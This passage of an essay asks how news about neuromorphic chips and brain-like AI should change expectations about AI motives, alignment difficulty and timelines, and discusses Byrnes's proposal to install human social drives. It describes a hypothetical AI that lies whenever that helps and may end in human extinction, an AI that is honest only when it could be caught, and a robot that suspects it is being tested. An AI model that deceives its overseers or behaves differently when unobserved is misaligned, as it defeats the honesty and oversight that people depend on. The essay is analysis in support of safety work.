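| | On graphics processors (800 systems) | On neuromorphic chips (200 systems) | Estimate after learning that the chip is neuromorphic |
|---|---|---|---|
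| No correlation | 160 have social drives | 40 have social drives | 20% |
| Weak correlation | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Strong correlation | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the last row, the chip is excellent evidence about whether a system has social drives, but it doesn't cause the system to have them. If a government made every laboratory switch to neuromorphic chips, the laboratories that had left out social drives would still leave them out. And if you could check a system's reward function for these drives directly, the chip would again be irrelevant.

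We don't usually know whether a system is brain-like, and its chip may also be evidence about that. Suppose that 5 percent of advanced systems on graphics processors are brain-like, compared with 40 percent of those on neuromorphic chips. Suppose also that 20 percent of brain-like systems have human-like social drives, whichever chip they use, and that no other systems do. Then a system on a neuromorphic chip has an 8 percent chance of having those drives, up from 1 percent on a graphics processor, but its chance of being brain-like without them also rises, from 4 percent to 32 percent. On these numbers, someone who hoped neuromorphic chips would make AI more humane should be more worried after learning that a system uses one.

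The real correlation is probably much weaker than that. Some chip designers attend workshops with people who want to give AI artificial emotions, but the language model on Loihi 2 learned to predict text like any other, and the company that sells SpiNNaker2 is moving into running customers' ordinary AI models. The incentives that hardware creates could strengthen the correlation later. For now, a neuromorphic chip is weak evidence of a brain-like design and even weaker evidence of human-like drives.

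### Five kinds of news

Different announcements about "brain-like" technology should therefore change different expectations. These are the changes that five of them would justify, taken one at a time:

| News | Drives | Interpretability | Difficulty of alignment | Arrival of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger neuromorphic chip | No change | No change | No change | Slightly sooner at most |
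| A cheaper spiking language model | No change | Worse if it stops writing out its reasoning | Developers must repeat safety tests | Slightly sooner if total costs fall |
| A local learning rule that rivals backpropagation | More AI that learns from reward, with any motives | Uncertain | Harder if systems keep learning in use | Possibly much sooner |
| An analogue system that learns in use | No change | Harder | Harder to test | Little change while such systems are small |
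| A working copy of the brain's drives | Large change | Slightly better | Possibly easier, depending on the drives | Little change, unless intelligence needs them |

Larger chips should change our expectations the least, although they get the most excited headlines. Suppose Intel announced a machine with 11.5 billion neurons, ten times as many as Hala Point. It would have more than an eighth as many neurons as a human brain, but only about one 670th as many connections. Even a brain-sized machine would lack the brain's wiring and learning rules, as did the 86-billion-neuron simulation on a conventional supercomputer.

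Eth's argument implies that more computing power could help or harm safety. Emulating a person takes more computation than running a looser imitation, so plentiful hardware makes it a little more likely that emulation, which he considers safer, comes first. But it also makes brute-force methods easier, and it means the first general AI could be very powerful or run in many copies from the start. These effects are the same whether or not the hardware uses spikes. Whether a big neuromorphic machine matters therefore depends on whether it can train large networks and what that costs compared with graphics processors.

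People assessing a spiking language model should look at its total cost. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of an answer, a model that uses 90 percent less electricity makes the answer only 9 percent cheaper. The electricity saving might matter little in a data centre and a lot in a battery-powered robot. Spikes alone are no reason to expect the model to have new motives, but developers should still repeat its safety tests.

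A local learning rule that could train a large language model as well as backpropagation does would matter far more than either of those, even if its inventors had demonstrated it only on graphics processors. It would remove the main obstacle to training large networks on neuromorphic chips and make it more practical for large systems to keep learning after their developers had tested them.

People should worry that the rule may turn out to be how the cortex learns, even though it wouldn't supply any motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has discovered how the cortex produces human intelligence and asks him what reward function to write. In this scenario, the system already works in a laboratory, and it pursues its reward ruthlessly, lying whenever that helps. He assumes that other groups could build the same thing within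 a year or two, quite possibly within months, and he thinks this would probably end in human extinction. The announcement should make this scenario seem closer, but it wouldn't mean that the scenario had begun, because a good learning rule is only part of what a cortex does.

An analogue system that learns in use should change our expectations mainly about testing, because it can't be copied exactly. How much that matters depends on what the system can do. A hearing aid that learns its owner's voice on an analogue chip may be safe even if it can't be duplicated. A general-purpose analogue agent would be a much bigger concern, and also a surprise, because Hinton expects digital systems to learn more. If one matched the best digital agents, people should reconsider how hard AI is to test, as well as Hinton's argument.

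### If someone copied the brain's drives

A working copy of the brain's social drives would change our expectations about drives more than any chip could, though it wouldn't be an advance in hardware. Byrnes has been working towards such a copy. His proposal, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) introduces to neuroscientists, is that researchers work out some of the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in an AI.

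In 2024, Byrnes published a sketch of how the relevant human drives might work, and he now concentrates on two of them. "Sympathy Reward" makes a person feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person, and he believes it grows into pride, honesty and respect for other people's wishes. He would leave out the versions that apply to enemies, which make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights.

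Suppose that 20 percent of brain-like systems have social drives, as before, and that someone publishes code for these two drives. If half the developers who would have left such drives out now used the code, the share would rise to 60 percent. The type of chip doesn't affect this result either, but developers' choices do, and a company may leave sympathy out if its AI earns more money without it.

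The drives wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. Byrnes thinks sympathy on its own could lead a powerful AI to maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. The AI might also care about the wrong things, ignoring people as most of us ignore bacteria, or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

He is more torn about approval. He suspects that people are honest partly because there is a small chance of getting caught, since he imagines being found out whenever he is tempted to lie. An AI clever enough never to be caught might have no such image to restrain it. But he notes that people also take pride in how they would look to someone who can't possibly catch them, such as a cartoon character. His worry is close to Herd's about people outside their usual society, and neither of them has resolved it.

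So a claim that someone has copied the brain's drives should prompt readers to ask which drives, and how the system behaves when it has more power than the people around it. One test of the household robot would be to let it break a plate when it has good reason to believe its owner will never find out. If it still tells her, that is better evidence of its honesty than any number of honest reports made while she is watching, though the robot might suspect a test.

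Interpretability would improve only slightly. Researchers who knew the reward function would have a better idea of what to look for, but would still have to find the goals the system had learned from it. The effect on timing depends on whether social drives are essential to developing human-level intelligence, a point on which Byrnes disagrees with Jilk and colleagues. If the drives are optional, copying them does little to make AI more capable, but if they are essential, the same discovery would make brain-like AI friendlier and also bring it sooner.

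### Whether the chips will arrive in time

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecast dates much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

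Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. Their methods now predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between about February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

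None of the trends behind the forecast involves neuromorphic chips. By Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two or three years to develop, so one started today would be ready between late 2028 and late 2029. Tan's plan for a new architecture at Intel extends to somewhere between 2036 and 2041. If the forecast is right, AI will take over AI research while running on hardware much like today's, and whatever goals it has will come from today's training methods.

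This is a good reason to give neuromorphic hardware little weight in thinking about the first AI systems that could be dangerous, though it would be a weaker one if progress slowed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the new forecast, including those of many sceptics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030, which could leave a year or so for a chip begun today to come into use. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues favour, would leave more time. If governments enforced one by tracking graphics processors, developers might also have a new reason to try other chips.

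AI could also make the chips arrive sooner by speeding up their design. Eth noted in 2017 that better AI can find better chip designs, and that better chips then help AI research. The speed-up would be uneven, though, because factories would still need time to make and test the chips. Suppose a neuromorphic chip needs 18 months of design and 12 months of manufacturing and testing. If AI makes the design work ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 30 months to about 14. A project that began in the middle of 2027 would then deliver a chip in the second half of 2028.

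But AI researchers wouldn't necessarily choose to design neuromorphic chips. They would probably begin with whatever made current models faster, and might decide that silicon works best when it doesn't imitate neurons. They could also use the processors that companies already own to run millions of experiments on learning rules or brain data. So the discoveries that would matter most for brain-like AI, about how the cortex learns and how social drives work, could come well before any new chip.

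The order of those two discoveries could matter a great deal. If AI researchers found the learning algorithm first, developers might have only the few months Byrnes imagines to find a reward function that was safe to use with it. The people directing the AI researchers could instead have them study social drives first, without waiting for a neuromorphic chip, so that work could be ready in advance.
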